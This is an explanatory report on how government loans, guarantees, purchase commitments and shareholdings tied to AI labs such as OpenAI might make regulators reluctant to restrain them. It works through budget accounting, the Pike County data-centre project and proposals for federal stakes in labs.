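# Government credit exposure to AI labs and its effect on regulators' willingness to restrain them

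## What counts as government credit exposure to an AI lab?

Government credit exposure to an AI lab is the amount a government stands to lose if the lab fails to pay its debts, or if another firm fails because it relied on the lab's payments. An AI lab here means a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Mistral. Governments lend to the companies that build advanced AI and its infrastructure, guarantee their debts and buy from them, and some are considering part-ownership. Governments also decide whether labs may train and release their models. This report is about whether these financial ties make governments less willing to restrain the labs.

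Suppose a finance ministry has guaranteed $10 billion that a lab borrowed to build a data centre. The lab plans to repay the money from sales of its newest model. A safety regulator in the same country tests that model, finds that it gives real help to people attacking power grids, and wants to halt its release. If the halt lasts, the lab may miss its payments, and the ministry will have to pay the lenders. The government could therefore lose money if its own regulator acts, even though nobody has lobbied or bribed anyone. The size and timing of the loss depend on the terms the ministry agreed to.

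### The instruments

In a direct loan, the state gives a lab money that the lab promises to repay, usually with interest, and the state loses whatever isn't repaid. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines direct loans broadly, including the purchase of a loan made by another lender and any financing arrangement that defers payment for more than 90 days, such as the sale of a government asset on credit. The 90-day clause matters for AI because labs need land and electricity as well as cash. A ministry that hands over a disused air base and lets the lab pay for it over ten years has made a loan. A public utility that builds a substation for one data centre and plans to recover the cost from twenty years of bills runs much the same risk, even where the arrangement isn't legally classed as credit, because the lab could leave before the cost is recovered.

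With a loan guarantee, a private lender supplies the money and the government promises to repay some or all of it if the borrower does not. The government loses what it pays the lender, minus whatever it later recovers from the borrower. It may also lose money without a formal default. The World Bank's *Assessing and Managing Credit Risk from Contingent Liabilities* (2019) notes that governments sometimes pay a single instalment to keep a borrower from defaulting, and may do so more than once over the life of a guarantee.

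An offtake commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a project's future output. Hoffman (2012), in *Project Finance Off-Take Sales Contracts*, calls such contracts the "linchpins" of project finance because they supply the revenue that lenders count on. A data centre's output is computing time, and the European Union's plans for AI gigafactories include commitments to buy it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) defines gigafactories as large facilities able to develop and run very large AI models. A Council note on the draft allows the EU to contribute by guaranteeing to buy access time worth up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure.

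How much the state can lose on an offtake commitment depends on whether the contract is take-and-pay or take-or-pay, terms that people often confuse. Under a take-and-pay contract, as Hoffman explains, the buyer pays only if the product exists, whereas under take-or-pay the buyer pays regardless, in return for the seller keeping the capacity ready. A government with a take-or-pay contract could therefore end up paying for computing time it no longer wants, perhaps because its own regulator has barred the model it meant to run. A presentation on the European Commission's website treats take-or-pay purchase agreements as contingent support, meaning support that costs money only if some event occurs. The state is the debtor in such a contract, so it has credit exposure in the narrow sense only if it pays in advance and the lab or data centre then fails to deliver.

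An equity stake, or ownership of shares, is not credit, because the company never promises to repay the money. For that reason, share purchases normally fall outside the American budget rules for loans, as House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* (2022) explains. A stake still gives the government a financial interest in the lab, and one that is more sensitive to the lab's fortunes than a loan. Shareholders can lose money the day news of a halt gets out, whereas lenders lose nothing as long as the lab keeps paying. In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid only after lenders. They also gain if the lab does very well, while lenders earn only interest.

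### Direct, indirect and implicit exposure

Exposure is direct when the lab owes the state money, or would owe it money if the state paid out on a guarantee. The ministry with the $10 billion guarantee is in this position, and it knows which lab it is exposed to and the size of the debt.

Exposure is indirect when the state lends to a power company, landlord or builder whose income depends on the lab. This exposure is harder to see because the lab may appear nowhere in the loan file. Its size depends on the share of the borrower's income that the lab provides and on how easily the borrower could find another customer. For example, the Department of Energy's *Office of Energy Dominance Financing* (2024, since updated) lists a $26.5 billion loan package for two subsidiaries of Southern Company, an American utility group. The package creates exposure to AI labs only to the extent that the utilities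 need payments from data centres to repay it, and that share can't be determined from the total.

Implicit exposure arises when people expect the state to rescue a lab although no law or contract obliges it to. The idea comes from public finance, where *Contingent Government Liabilities* (Polackova, 1998) classifies what governments may have to pay in two ways. A liability is explicit if a law or contract establishes it, and implicit if it is a "moral" obligation that rests on public expectations and political pressure. One of the paper's examples of an implicit liability is the failure of a large bank whose debts the state never guaranteed. A liability is also direct if it is certain to fall due, like a pension fixed by law, and contingent if it depends on an event. "Direct" in this sense doesn't refer to who the debtor is. The ministry's guarantee is therefore explicit and contingent, and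 an expected rescue of the same lab is implicit and contingent.

An implicit guarantee has no face value because nobody has written down a limit. According to the OECD, governments often neither measure nor disclose such obligations, and experience shows that they are difficult to deny once a crisis has begun. Saxena (2017) notes in *How to Strengthen the Management of Government Guarantees* that they are also impossible to enforce in court. A lab's creditors may therefore lend because they expect a rescue that the government has never discussed.

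One lab's failure could trigger several forms of government credit exposure at once. The finance ministry would have to pay on a guarantee, a company that borrowed from the energy ministry would lose its main customer, and the cabinet would face calls for a rescue. A government will underestimate its exposure if it counts one ministry at a time or includes only contracts that name the lab.

### What a guarantee costs

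The simplest measure is the maximum loss, which for the ministry is the full $10 billion, plus interest if the guarantee covers interest. Most guarantees never cost anything like their maximum, so analysts also calculate an expected loss. The World Bank's formula multiplies the amount exposed by the probability that the borrower gets into distress and by the share of the money that the government then fails to recover. Say the lab has a 20% chance of defaulting over the life of the loan, and the ministry could get back 40% of what it pays out by selling the chips and buildings:

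$10 billion × 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = $1.2 billion

The ministry will lose either nothing, if the lab pays, or $6 billion, if it defaults, but never the expected $1.2 billion. The World Bank works through an almost identical case and stresses that the most likely loss is zero, even though the expected loss is well above it. Expected loss is a good forecast for a large and varied collection of guarantees, where the failures average out, but a poor one for a few big guarantees to similar borrowers. Three labs that buy the same chips and compete for the same customers could easily fail together, and the chips would then fetch less because so many would be for sale at once. The EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE's Loan Authority* (2026) puts the lifetime loss rate of the American Energy Department's loan programmes at around 2%, but that figure is also an average, taken over many projects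 since 2005, and is little guide to what one very large loan might lose.

A budget that records only cash shows nothing on the day a ministry signs a loan guarantee, because no money moves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) notes in *Section 185—Federal Credit* (2025) that guarantees "appear costless initially" because claims generally arrive several years after the decision. Direct loans, by contrast, look more expensive than they are, since a $10 billion loan is recorded as $10 billion of spending even though most of it should be repaid. According to the House Budget Committee Democrats, this gave Congress an incentive to choose guarantees over loans simply because of the timing of the entries. Saxena adds that because guarantees are outside the budget, they tend to escape the legislative scrutiny that ordinary spending gets.

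The American remedy is the credit subsidy cost, the expected lifetime cost to the government of a loan or guarantee in today's money. For a guarantee, officials estimate each year's payouts, subtract that year's expected fees and recoveries, and discount the result at the interest rate on Treasury debt of the same maturity. If the ministry expects any default to come in the fifth year, and the Treasury rate is 4%, the $1.2 billion falls to about $0.99 billion. An upfront fee of 1% of the loan, or $100 million, would reduce the cost to about $0.89 billion. If the fee is high enough, the cost is negative and the guarantee appears in the budget as a gain.

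Under the OMB's rules an agency needs an appropriation for this cost before it can commit itself. The money then goes into a reserve against default claims, and the agency normally reestimates the cost every year. The two methods compare as follows for the ministry's guarantee, leaving out fees and discounting:

| Event | Cash budget | Credit subsidy cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry signs the guarantee | 0 | $1.2 billion |
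| Officials raise the chance of default from 20% to 40% | 0 | $1.2 billion more |
| Lab defaults and the ministry pays the lenders | $10 billion out | $3.6 billion more |
| Ministry sells the chips and buildings | $4 billion in | 0 (already in the estimate) |
| Total | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Both columns reach the same total, but the second starts on the day of signing and also records the cost of events short of default. If a regulator's halt led officials to double their estimate of the chance of default, it would add $1.2 billion to the guarantee's recorded cost before the lab had missed a payment. In the United States, a standing authority covers such upward reestimates, so Congress would not have to vote on the money again.

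That assumes the halt would count as new information about the borrower. The OMB separately classifies a government action as a modification if it changes a loan's cost and the original estimate did not assume it. An agency needs an appropriation before making a modification that raises the cost. Read literally, the definition might cover a regulator's halt, though it would be odd for a safety regulator to need an appropriation. However, the OMB's examples concern loan terms, loan sales and debt collection, and it decides unclear cases individually.

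The subsidy cost also omits some potential losses. The U.S. Code excludes "incidental effects" on government receipts and outlays, which seem to include the loss of taxes from a failed lab. And because the method discounts at Treasury rates, it does not charge for market risk, the risk that losses will come when the whole economy is doing badly. *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the average cost of federal lending to businesses at 0.1% of the amount lent under the official method and 8.4% under a "fair-value" method, which charges for market risk as a private lender would. The CBO considers the fair-value figure more comprehensive. Defenders of the official method reply that the government borrows at Treasury rates, so a fair-value budget would record a charge that taxpayers never pay. Congress has debated the issue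 periodically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*. For a lab whose finances rise and fall with the stock market, the choice of method could determine whether a guarantee looks nearly free or quite expensive.

### Who lends and who regulates

Several kinds of public body can acquire a stake in an AI lab. In the United States, the CBO lists the Department of Energy, the Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation among lenders to business. One stated aim of the Energy Department's lending office is to help "win the AI race". In other countries, the lender may be a finance ministry or a state development bank. Treasuries and sovereign wealth funds can own shares, and almost any ministry can be a customer. The regulator may be an independent agency or an office inside a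 ministry that is also responsible for promoting industry.

If one body both lends and regulates, the official who would order a lab to halt also has to answer for the loss. If two ministries share the work, the lender has to persuade the regulator or appeal to the president or cabinet, which tends to leave evidence. An independent regulator may not know the loan exists. Even with separate offices, the government still has a financial interest in the lab, because the same treasury bears the loss and the same head of government may answer for both offices. The European Commission launched the plan behind the gigafactories and also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A regulator in another country, or in a state or province that has lent nothing, has no such stake in the lab's debts, though it may have other reasons to be lenient.

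### Restraint and forbearance

Restraint means any official act, taken on safety grounds, that fines a lab or delays, limits or stops its training or release of a model. Examples include an order to postpone a release for further tests and a fine for skipping a required safety report. The term excludes antitrust cases and a lender's refusal to extend a loan because the lab's accounts look weak, even if the refusal slows the lab more than any fine would.

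Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply a rule or penalty that the facts warrant. (Lenders and the OMB's rules use the word to mean leniency toward a borrower who is behind on payments.) In the ministry's case, the regulator forbears if the law requires it to halt models that help people attack power grids, its tests show that this model does so, and it allows the release anyway. It is not forbearance if the tests are inconclusive or the regulator has no legal power to halt models, although in each case the public would see a model on sale and a regulator that did nothing. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know what the rule required and what the regulator knew at the time.

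## How much do governments have at stake in AI labs now?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of the US government lending money to a leading AI lab or guaranteeing a lab's debts. Its exposure is almost entirely indirect. The Department of Energy has agreed to lend about $29 billion to electricity companies that serve or may serve data centres, and it is the landlord for part of a huge data-centre project for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. Japan's public lenders have more credit at risk in that project than the US government. There have also been talks about giving the US government shares in labs, which would give it a much more direct interest in them, but neither the government nor any lab has announced a deal.

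| Item | Government | Kind of exposure | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan to a lab, or guarantee of its debts | US | Direct | None on public record | OpenAI denied wanting guarantees for data centres in November 2025 |
| Loans to two Southern Company utilities | US | Indirect | An unknown part of $26.5 billion | Closed February 2026 |
| Loan for American Electric Power's transmission lines | US | Indirect | An unknown part of $1.6 billion | Closed |
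| Loan to restart the Crane nuclear plant | US | Indirect, through Microsoft | $1 billion | Closed |
| Land lease and cleanup payments in Pike County | US | Indirect | Undisclosed | Announced March 2026 |
| Share of the cash from the Pike County gas plant | US | Indirect (a profit share, not credit) | Depends on the plant's earnings | Plant not yet built |
| Loans and loan insurance for the same gas plant | Japan | Indirect | $1.9 billion so far, of a planned $33.3 billion | First loan signed April 2026 |
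| Payments in place of property tax | Pike County | Indirect | Up to $1.5 billion | Non-binding terms, November 2026 |
| Advance purchases of computing time from gigafactories | EU | Direct or indirect, depending on the seller | At most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment | Planned |
| 5% of OpenAI's shares | US | Ownership, not credit | Nothing yet | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Rescue of a failing lab | Any | Implicit | No figure exists | No promise |

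Adding up the amounts would give a meaningless total. Some are the full amount of a loan, of which only a small part depends on AI labs, and others are income that a government hopes to receive.

### What OpenAI asked for

The public argument over guarantees began in autumn 2025. OpenAI sent the White House science office proposals for federal support on 27 October. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, rejected the idea the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

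Altman's denial covered only OpenAI's data centres. A federal guarantee for a power company or chip factory would be consistent with what he wrote, and could also make OpenAI's expansion cheaper.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured, and on 18 November she wrote to two White House officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to ask for details of any plans to help AI companies and any meetings about them. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) quotes her as saying that OpenAI's requests included wider tax incentives and loan guarantees. Only the guarantees would create credit exposure. A tax credit costs the government money whether the lab succeeds or fails, so a regulator who halts a model doesn't put that money at risk.

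Warren also suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to step in if its bets failed. She cited a very large quarterly loss, tens of billions of dollars of debt and complicated financing deals. These are reasons to think that OpenAI could get into trouble, but they are weak evidence that any entanglement is deliberate. The next section discusses whether a government would rescue a lab without having promised to.

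### The Energy Department's loans

The Department of Energy has more money available to lend for AI's electricity supply than any other federal lender. Congress gave it $250 billion of lending authority in 2022 for what is now the Energy Dominance Financing Program. According to the EFI Foundation, the Biden administration used $47 billion and the Trump administration had used $56 billion by October 2026. The department can lend the remaining $147 billion until 30 September 2028. The government has nothing at stake in the unused part, because lending authority is only a limit on what the department may lend. But using it all by the deadline would mean lending more than $6 billion a month, over twice the department's average pace since January 2025. Officials who want to use the authority before it expires may look favourably on large borrowers, and utilities that are building for data centres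 are among the largest.

The biggest loan so far is the $26.5 billion package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, two Southern Company subsidiaries. *Powering America's AI Future*, a Department of Energy web page about electricity for data centres, lists the package among the department's contributions and says it is expected to add more than 16 gigawatts of power. The department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) more cautiously says the loans will "build or upgrade" that amount.

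A lab's failure would lead to a loss on these loans only after several steps. Suppose Georgia Power builds a plant mainly for a data centre, and the lab that rents the data centre collapses. The utility would first try to sell the power to somebody else. If that didn't cover the cost, it could ask state regulators to let it charge its other customers more. The department would lose money only if the utility still couldn't repay its debts, which is unlikely for a large regulated company with millions of customers who can't switch supplier. Georgia's households would probably pay for a lab's failure long before the US Treasury did, though a governor or president might worry as much about higher electricity bills as about a loss on the loans.

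The department has also lent $1.6 billion to American Electric Power (AEP), another utility group, to rebuild around 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states, including Ohio. The department says the loan is meant to make the grid more reliable, and does not link the lines to any particular data centre. AEP's Ohio subsidiary is a partner in the Pike County project, so trouble with that project could weaken a group that already owes the department money.

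A third loan, of $1 billion, helps the power company Constellation restart the 835-megawatt Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has contracted to buy. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing, but it would still owe Constellation for the electricity if OpenAI failed. Repayment therefore depends on Microsoft's ability to pay, which is much less in doubt than a lab's. The department's $17.5 billion conditional loan for parts for ten large reactors is even less exposed to the labs, since nobody has to sell those reactors' power to one.

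### The Pike County project

In Pike County, the US government has leased land for a lab's data centre and arranged for an ally to pay for the power plant, apparently without signing any financial contract with the lab. The project involves nearly every kind of indirect exposure.

The site is a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon. In March 2026 the Departments of Energy and Commerce announced a partnership with AEP Ohio and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to redevelop it. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is the developer. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing federal land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which has agreed in return to pay for faster cleanup of the contaminated site. The campus also includes private land. The department has not published the rent or the value of the cleanup payments. It is a creditor of SB Energy for any rent or cleanup payments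 that are due but unpaid, and SB Energy's income will come mostly from OpenAI.

SB Energy plans to build 10 GW of generating capacity, at least 9.2 GW of it fueled by natural gas. It has also agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations so that other customers don't have to. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas generation under a trade deal. According to Power Magazine, Japan pledged up to $550 billion in that deal for projects in the United States, in return for a 15% cap on most American tariffs on its goods.

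Japan and the United States set the terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* signed in September 2025. The US president selects each investment on the advice of a committee chaired by the commerce secretary. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. Japan may refuse, but it would then lose part of its share of the returns, and the president could raise tariffs on its exports. The US government sets up a separate company for each investment and either manages it or chooses representatives to do so.

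Japan and the United States split the cash from each investment equally until each has received a set amount, which the memorandum calls the "deemed allocation amount". After that, the United States takes 90%. The set amount consists of interest on the outstanding money plus a slice of the original sum, normally a twentieth, and anything left unpaid from earlier periods. Suppose Japan had paid in the full $33.3 billion and the interest rate were 5%. In the first year the amount would be:

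$33.3 billion × 0.05 + $33.3 billion ÷ 20 = $3.33 billion

The investment would have to distribute twice that, or $6.66 billion, before the 90% share began. If it distributed $4 billion, each government would receive $2 billion. Japan would be $1.33 billion behind on recovering its money with interest, and the shortfall would carry over to later years. The United States would also receive $1.33 billion less than it might have, but it would still be $2 billion better off than without the deal, because it put in none of the $33.3 billion.

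So the American interest in the plant resembles a free shareholding more than a loan. If OpenAI's data centre stops buying power, the Treasury would lose future income. The memorandum also connects this interest with the government's regulatory role, saying that the United States "intends to expedite" the projects' regulatory processes, as far as the law allows, and to look for customers for their output. That passage concerns matters such as building and environmental permits and doesn't mention the release of AI models. The memorandum is not legally binding.

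Japan is raising its share largely through public credit. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) signed the first loan in April 2026. According to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026), it is lending about $630 million to an American company in which it also owns shares, and private banks are lending the same company about $1.26 billion. A public insurer, Nippon Export and Investment Insurance, covers the banks' loan, so the Japanese state carries most of the credit risk on the combined $1.9 billion. Japan's exposure could grow a great deal, because this first instalment is only about 6% of the planned $33.3 billion.

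In August JBIC made two similar loans for gas plants, $801 million for one in Pennsylvania and $739 million for one in Texas. Including the insured bank loans, Japanese public credit now supports about $6.5 billion of borrowing for the three plants. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reports that Japan and the United States will jointly own the Texas and Pennsylvania projects, and that the American power company NextEra will build them. The Ohio plant is the only one of the three with a publicly named lab as a user of its power.

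OpenAI became the data centre's tenant in August 2026. According to the chipmaker Nvidia (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The 10 GW of generation will support about 8 GW of computing equipment, after cooling and other losses. The first capacity should open in 2028, and *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives 2032 as the date of the last phase. OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy, alongside SoftBank and now Nvidia, which is putting in $1.5 billion. If OpenAI failed, SB Energy would lose its tenant and a shareholder's support at the same time.

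Lenders may hesitate to finance a 20-year project for a tenant with large losses. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that leading labs often lack the credit to secure such sites by themselves. Nvidia has therefore agreed to guarantee the first 4.25 GW, with an option to extend the guarantee to the remaining 3.75 GW. It expects each generation of its equipment at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, which helps explain why it would take the risk. A private company is thus providing roughly the kind of backstop that Friar had suggested the government might offer.

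Nvidia's Ohio guarantee has a cap of $105 billion, down from the $250 billion that newspapers reported in July. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes its terms, based on Nvidia's filing with the American securities regulator. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell the property. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall. For example, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and the buildings sold for $45 billion, Nvidia would pay $15 billion. OpenAI would have to reimburse Nvidia, but a claim on an insolvent company may be worth very little.

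On 18 November 2026, Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding list of terms that negotiators had finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026). The terms would exempt each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In exchange, the company would pay $1.5 billion if it built all seventeen planned buildings. Only $120 million of this, or 8%, would be due whether or not any building operated. The rest would go to the county, two school districts and several other local bodies, at about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. The company would pay another $300 million in three parts, as construction financing closed for the first, third and fifth buildings, provided that a new port authority exempted its building materials from sales tax.

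The county will have little say over OpenAI's models, but its schools could come to depend on income from the data centre. If they do, the county's representatives in the state legislature and Congress would probably oppose anything that might leave the buildings empty.

### Who loses if OpenAI stops paying?

How much governments have at stake depends heavily on the date. Nvidia's guarantee takes effect for each building as it enters service, between 2028 and 2030, so it covers nothing today. If OpenAI collapsed in 2027, SB Energy, its shareholders and its construction lenders would take the first losses. Japan would have financed a half-built power plant with no obvious large customer nearby. The Department of Energy might have to find another way to pay for the faster cleanup, and Pike County would have received little beyond some of its early payments.

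If OpenAI defaulted after the buildings opened, Nvidia would shield others from many of the losses. SB Energy would lose rent while it looked for a new tenant, and Nvidia would then make up part of the shortfall. The second half of the campus would have no such protection unless Nvidia took up its option. Even for the first half, the protection would be weakest when it was most needed, because if OpenAI collapsed, demand for AI computing would probably be falling too. The buildings would then be hard to let, and Nvidia's own sales would be dropping. Lenders call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor is likely to be in trouble at the same time as the borrower.

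The guarantee is less certain to protect the public money in the power plant, because accounts of it differ. Dina describes a promise about the value of the buildings, not about OpenAI's rent. Nvidia says the guarantee supports defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value, and Fortune (2026) describes it similarly. If Nvidia does cover some of the power payments, part of the plant's income would continue after a default, which would help both Japan and the United States. A guarantee of the buildings' value alone would not directly help the plant. Nvidia's account deserves more weight because the contract is its own, but it doesn't break down the $105 billion.

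The announcements also don't make clear who will own the gas plant, or whether SB Energy, OpenAI or a utility will be legally bound to buy its power. The Department of Energy says that SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to electricity rates under which the project pays for new plants and lines even if it doesn't use them. That agreement was still only a plan when it was announced, and its value would depend on whether the company that signed it could pay. In February 2026 Power Magazine noted that neither the government nor the developer had disclosed the financing structure, and later announcements have disclosed only part of it. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the plant.

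The most important gap for safety regulation is what would happen if a regulator stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI would still owe its rent unless the lease contains an unusual exception. It would have less revenue, but it could draw on its other products, its savings and its investors. A halt of a few weeks is very unlikely to cost either government anything at Pike County. A long halt, or a series of them, could if it made investors unwilling to keep funding OpenAI's losses.

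Japan bears most of the public credit risk but has no authority over whether OpenAI may release a model in the United States. The US government can influence that decision but, as far as the announcements show, has lent nothing to the project. Any losses to Japan could affect an American safety decision only through diplomacy or through American officials' wish to keep $550 billion of Japanese investment on track.

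### Proposals for federal shares in labs

A shareholding would tie the government to a lab's fortunes without any of these intermediaries. In June 2026, Deutscher (*US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026) and Chen (*The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, 2026) covered reports of such discussions. Chen noted that the details of a deal with OpenAI were not final. On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Reuters (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). According to Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026), Altman was proposing that each of the leading AI companies give 5% of its shares to an American sovereign fund.

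The argument for giving the US government a stake in OpenAI is that the public would share in the wealth AI creates. But Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points to the conflict between regulating a company and profiting from it. No transfer of shares is on the public record as of early December 2026.

The government would not have paid for the shares, but it would still have their value to protect. A 5% stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion. If a regulator's halt cut the lab's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, and everybody could see the loss the same day if the shares traded publicly. In the previous section's example, a halt that doubled the chance of default on a $10 billion guarantee raised its recorded cost by $1.2 billion. A gift of shares could therefore give the government more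 to lose from a safety decision than a large guarantee would, even though the shares would never appear in the budget as a risk.

If the fund owned 5% of every leading lab, as in Altman's wider version, halting one lab's model might cost the fund little, since customers could move to a rival it also part-owned. But a rule that slowed all the labs would reduce the value of the whole portfolio. The government would have less reason to protect any single lab and more reason to avoid strict rules for the industry. Much would also depend on whether the shares carried votes, when the fund could sell them, and whether its managers answered to the same officials as the regulator.

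### Contracts and stakes elsewhere

Governments also buy from labs. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such purchases create hardly any credit exposure unless the customer pays in advance, and the department is not committed to spending the full $200 million. But a department that has come to rely on a lab's system could lose the use of it, which may give the department a reason to oppose a halt even when no money is at risk.

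Outside the United States, Japan's lending is the clearest example of public credit whose repayment depends partly on a lab. Governments elsewhere more often provide support through subsidies, purchases or shares. Canada committed up to C$240 million in December 2024 to help Cohere, a Toronto lab, obtain computing power. That is credit exposure only to the extent that Cohere must repay the money. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered cooperation on infrastructure and public services but committed no public money.

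France has a more lasting interest because its public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, the leading French lab. The European Commission, which would enforce the AI Act against Mistral, owns no shares in it, but the French government has a vote when EU countries negotiate changes to the rules. The EU's planned gigafactory purchases would expose the EU directly to a lab only if the lab helped run a gigafactory and was paid in advance.

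The Gulf states hold shares in foreign labs. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. These governments could lose a lot if American regulators restrained the labs, but they don't decide what the labs may train or release in the United States and, like Japan, could only lobby the U.S. government.

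In China the state both invests in AI labs and regulates them. Funds belonging to the city of Hangzhou, among others, have bought shares in the lab Zhipu, and providers of generative AI services generally have to register with the authorities before offering them to the public. The city and the national agency that oversees registration are separate bodies, but both ultimately answer to the same party leadership.

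## Would a government rescue a failing AI lab without having promised to?

A government might, though probably not by giving cash to a single company. In the United States, bailing out an AI lab would be unpopular, and rival labs could take on most of its customers. A rescue is more likely if the lab's failure threatens other labs and their lenders, or if the armed forces depend on its models. Governments can also help a struggling lab by relaxing the rules it has to follow, which is politically much easier than giving it money.

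### Why a promise never to rescue is hard to keep

An implicit guarantee starts with lenders guessing what a government would do in a crisis. *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992) quotes a federal audit of companies such as Fannie Mae, which Congress created to support mortgage lending. The government had no legal duty to protect these companies' creditors, but the companies' federal ties led creditors to behave "like insured depositors". The government took over Fannie Mae in 2008.

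Lenders who expect a rescue will accept a lower interest rate, even if the government has promised nothing. In the earlier example, lenders who expected no rescue would face an expected loss of $1.2 billion on their $10 billion. If they think the government would repay them in half of all defaults, their expected loss falls to $600 million.

A government can announce that it will never rescue an AI lab, which would make lenders more careful if they believed it. Suppose a lab is later about to default, a rescue would cost $20 billion, and officials expect a collapse to cost the government $50 billion in lost taxes and unemployment payments. The lenders have already lent the money, so keeping the promise can't make those loans more careful, and it would cost the government $30 billion more than breaking it. Lenders can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise when it is made. Economists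 call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

The government still has a reason to keep a promise not to rescue the lab, because a rescue would make future lenders more reckless. But that harm may come years later, under another president, while the job losses and falling share prices from a failure would come immediately.

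Putting a promise not to bail out firms into law helps only a little, since the legislature can change the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, had the stated aim of "ending bailouts", and President Obama said that Americans "will never again be asked to foot the bill" for Wall Street's mistakes (*A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, 2016). Two years later, Block said in effect that such pledges were "simply not credible", arguing that Congress would abandon them if a failure looked devastating enough (Martin, *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*, 2012). In 2023 regulators guaranteed all deposits at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, including those far above the legal insurance limit.

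Officials have already sent mixed signals about AI. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief floated a federal "backstop", and in an interview published the same day Sam Altman said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Eighteen days later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, took this as groundwork for a bailout. He may be reading too much into it, since Sacks didn't mention public money and a fear of recession is just as good an argument against regulation, but a government that wanted to break its promise would use the same argument.

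### The case that labs are too big to fail

The labs' weight in the stock market is mostly indirect. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calculates that the eight largest American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 in March 2026. The top eight made up 15% at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Most of these companies build AI models or supply those who do. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed, but their failure would hit the companies that sell them chips and computing.

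The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, and recovered only about a percentage point the next day (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Investors sold because they expected Congress and the states to crack down on AI and data centres, according to *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026). President Trump told voters they had only themselves to blame (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). If the prospect of restraint can cause such a fall, a president who cares about share prices has a reason to avoid restraint even if the government has lent nothing. However, a fall in share prices isn't a bankruptcy, and governments seldom compensate shareholders for such losses.

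The GDP argument is less certain than Sacks made it sound. The Open Markets Institute cites later data suggesting that AI added little, if anything, to American GDP in 2025. Estimates differ partly because a data centre full of imported chips adds much more to spending than to domestic production. A sudden halt to construction would still hurt builders and equipment suppliers. Five large technology companies planned to spend $770 billion on data centres and related equipment in 2026.

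Long contracts spread a lab's troubles to other companies. OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio, for example, ties SB Energy's income and Nvidia's guarantee to OpenAI's survival. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that each such deal gives another party an interest in OpenAI's survival, and that these parties could lobby for a rescue. They include foreign governments that have made infrastructure agreements with the company.

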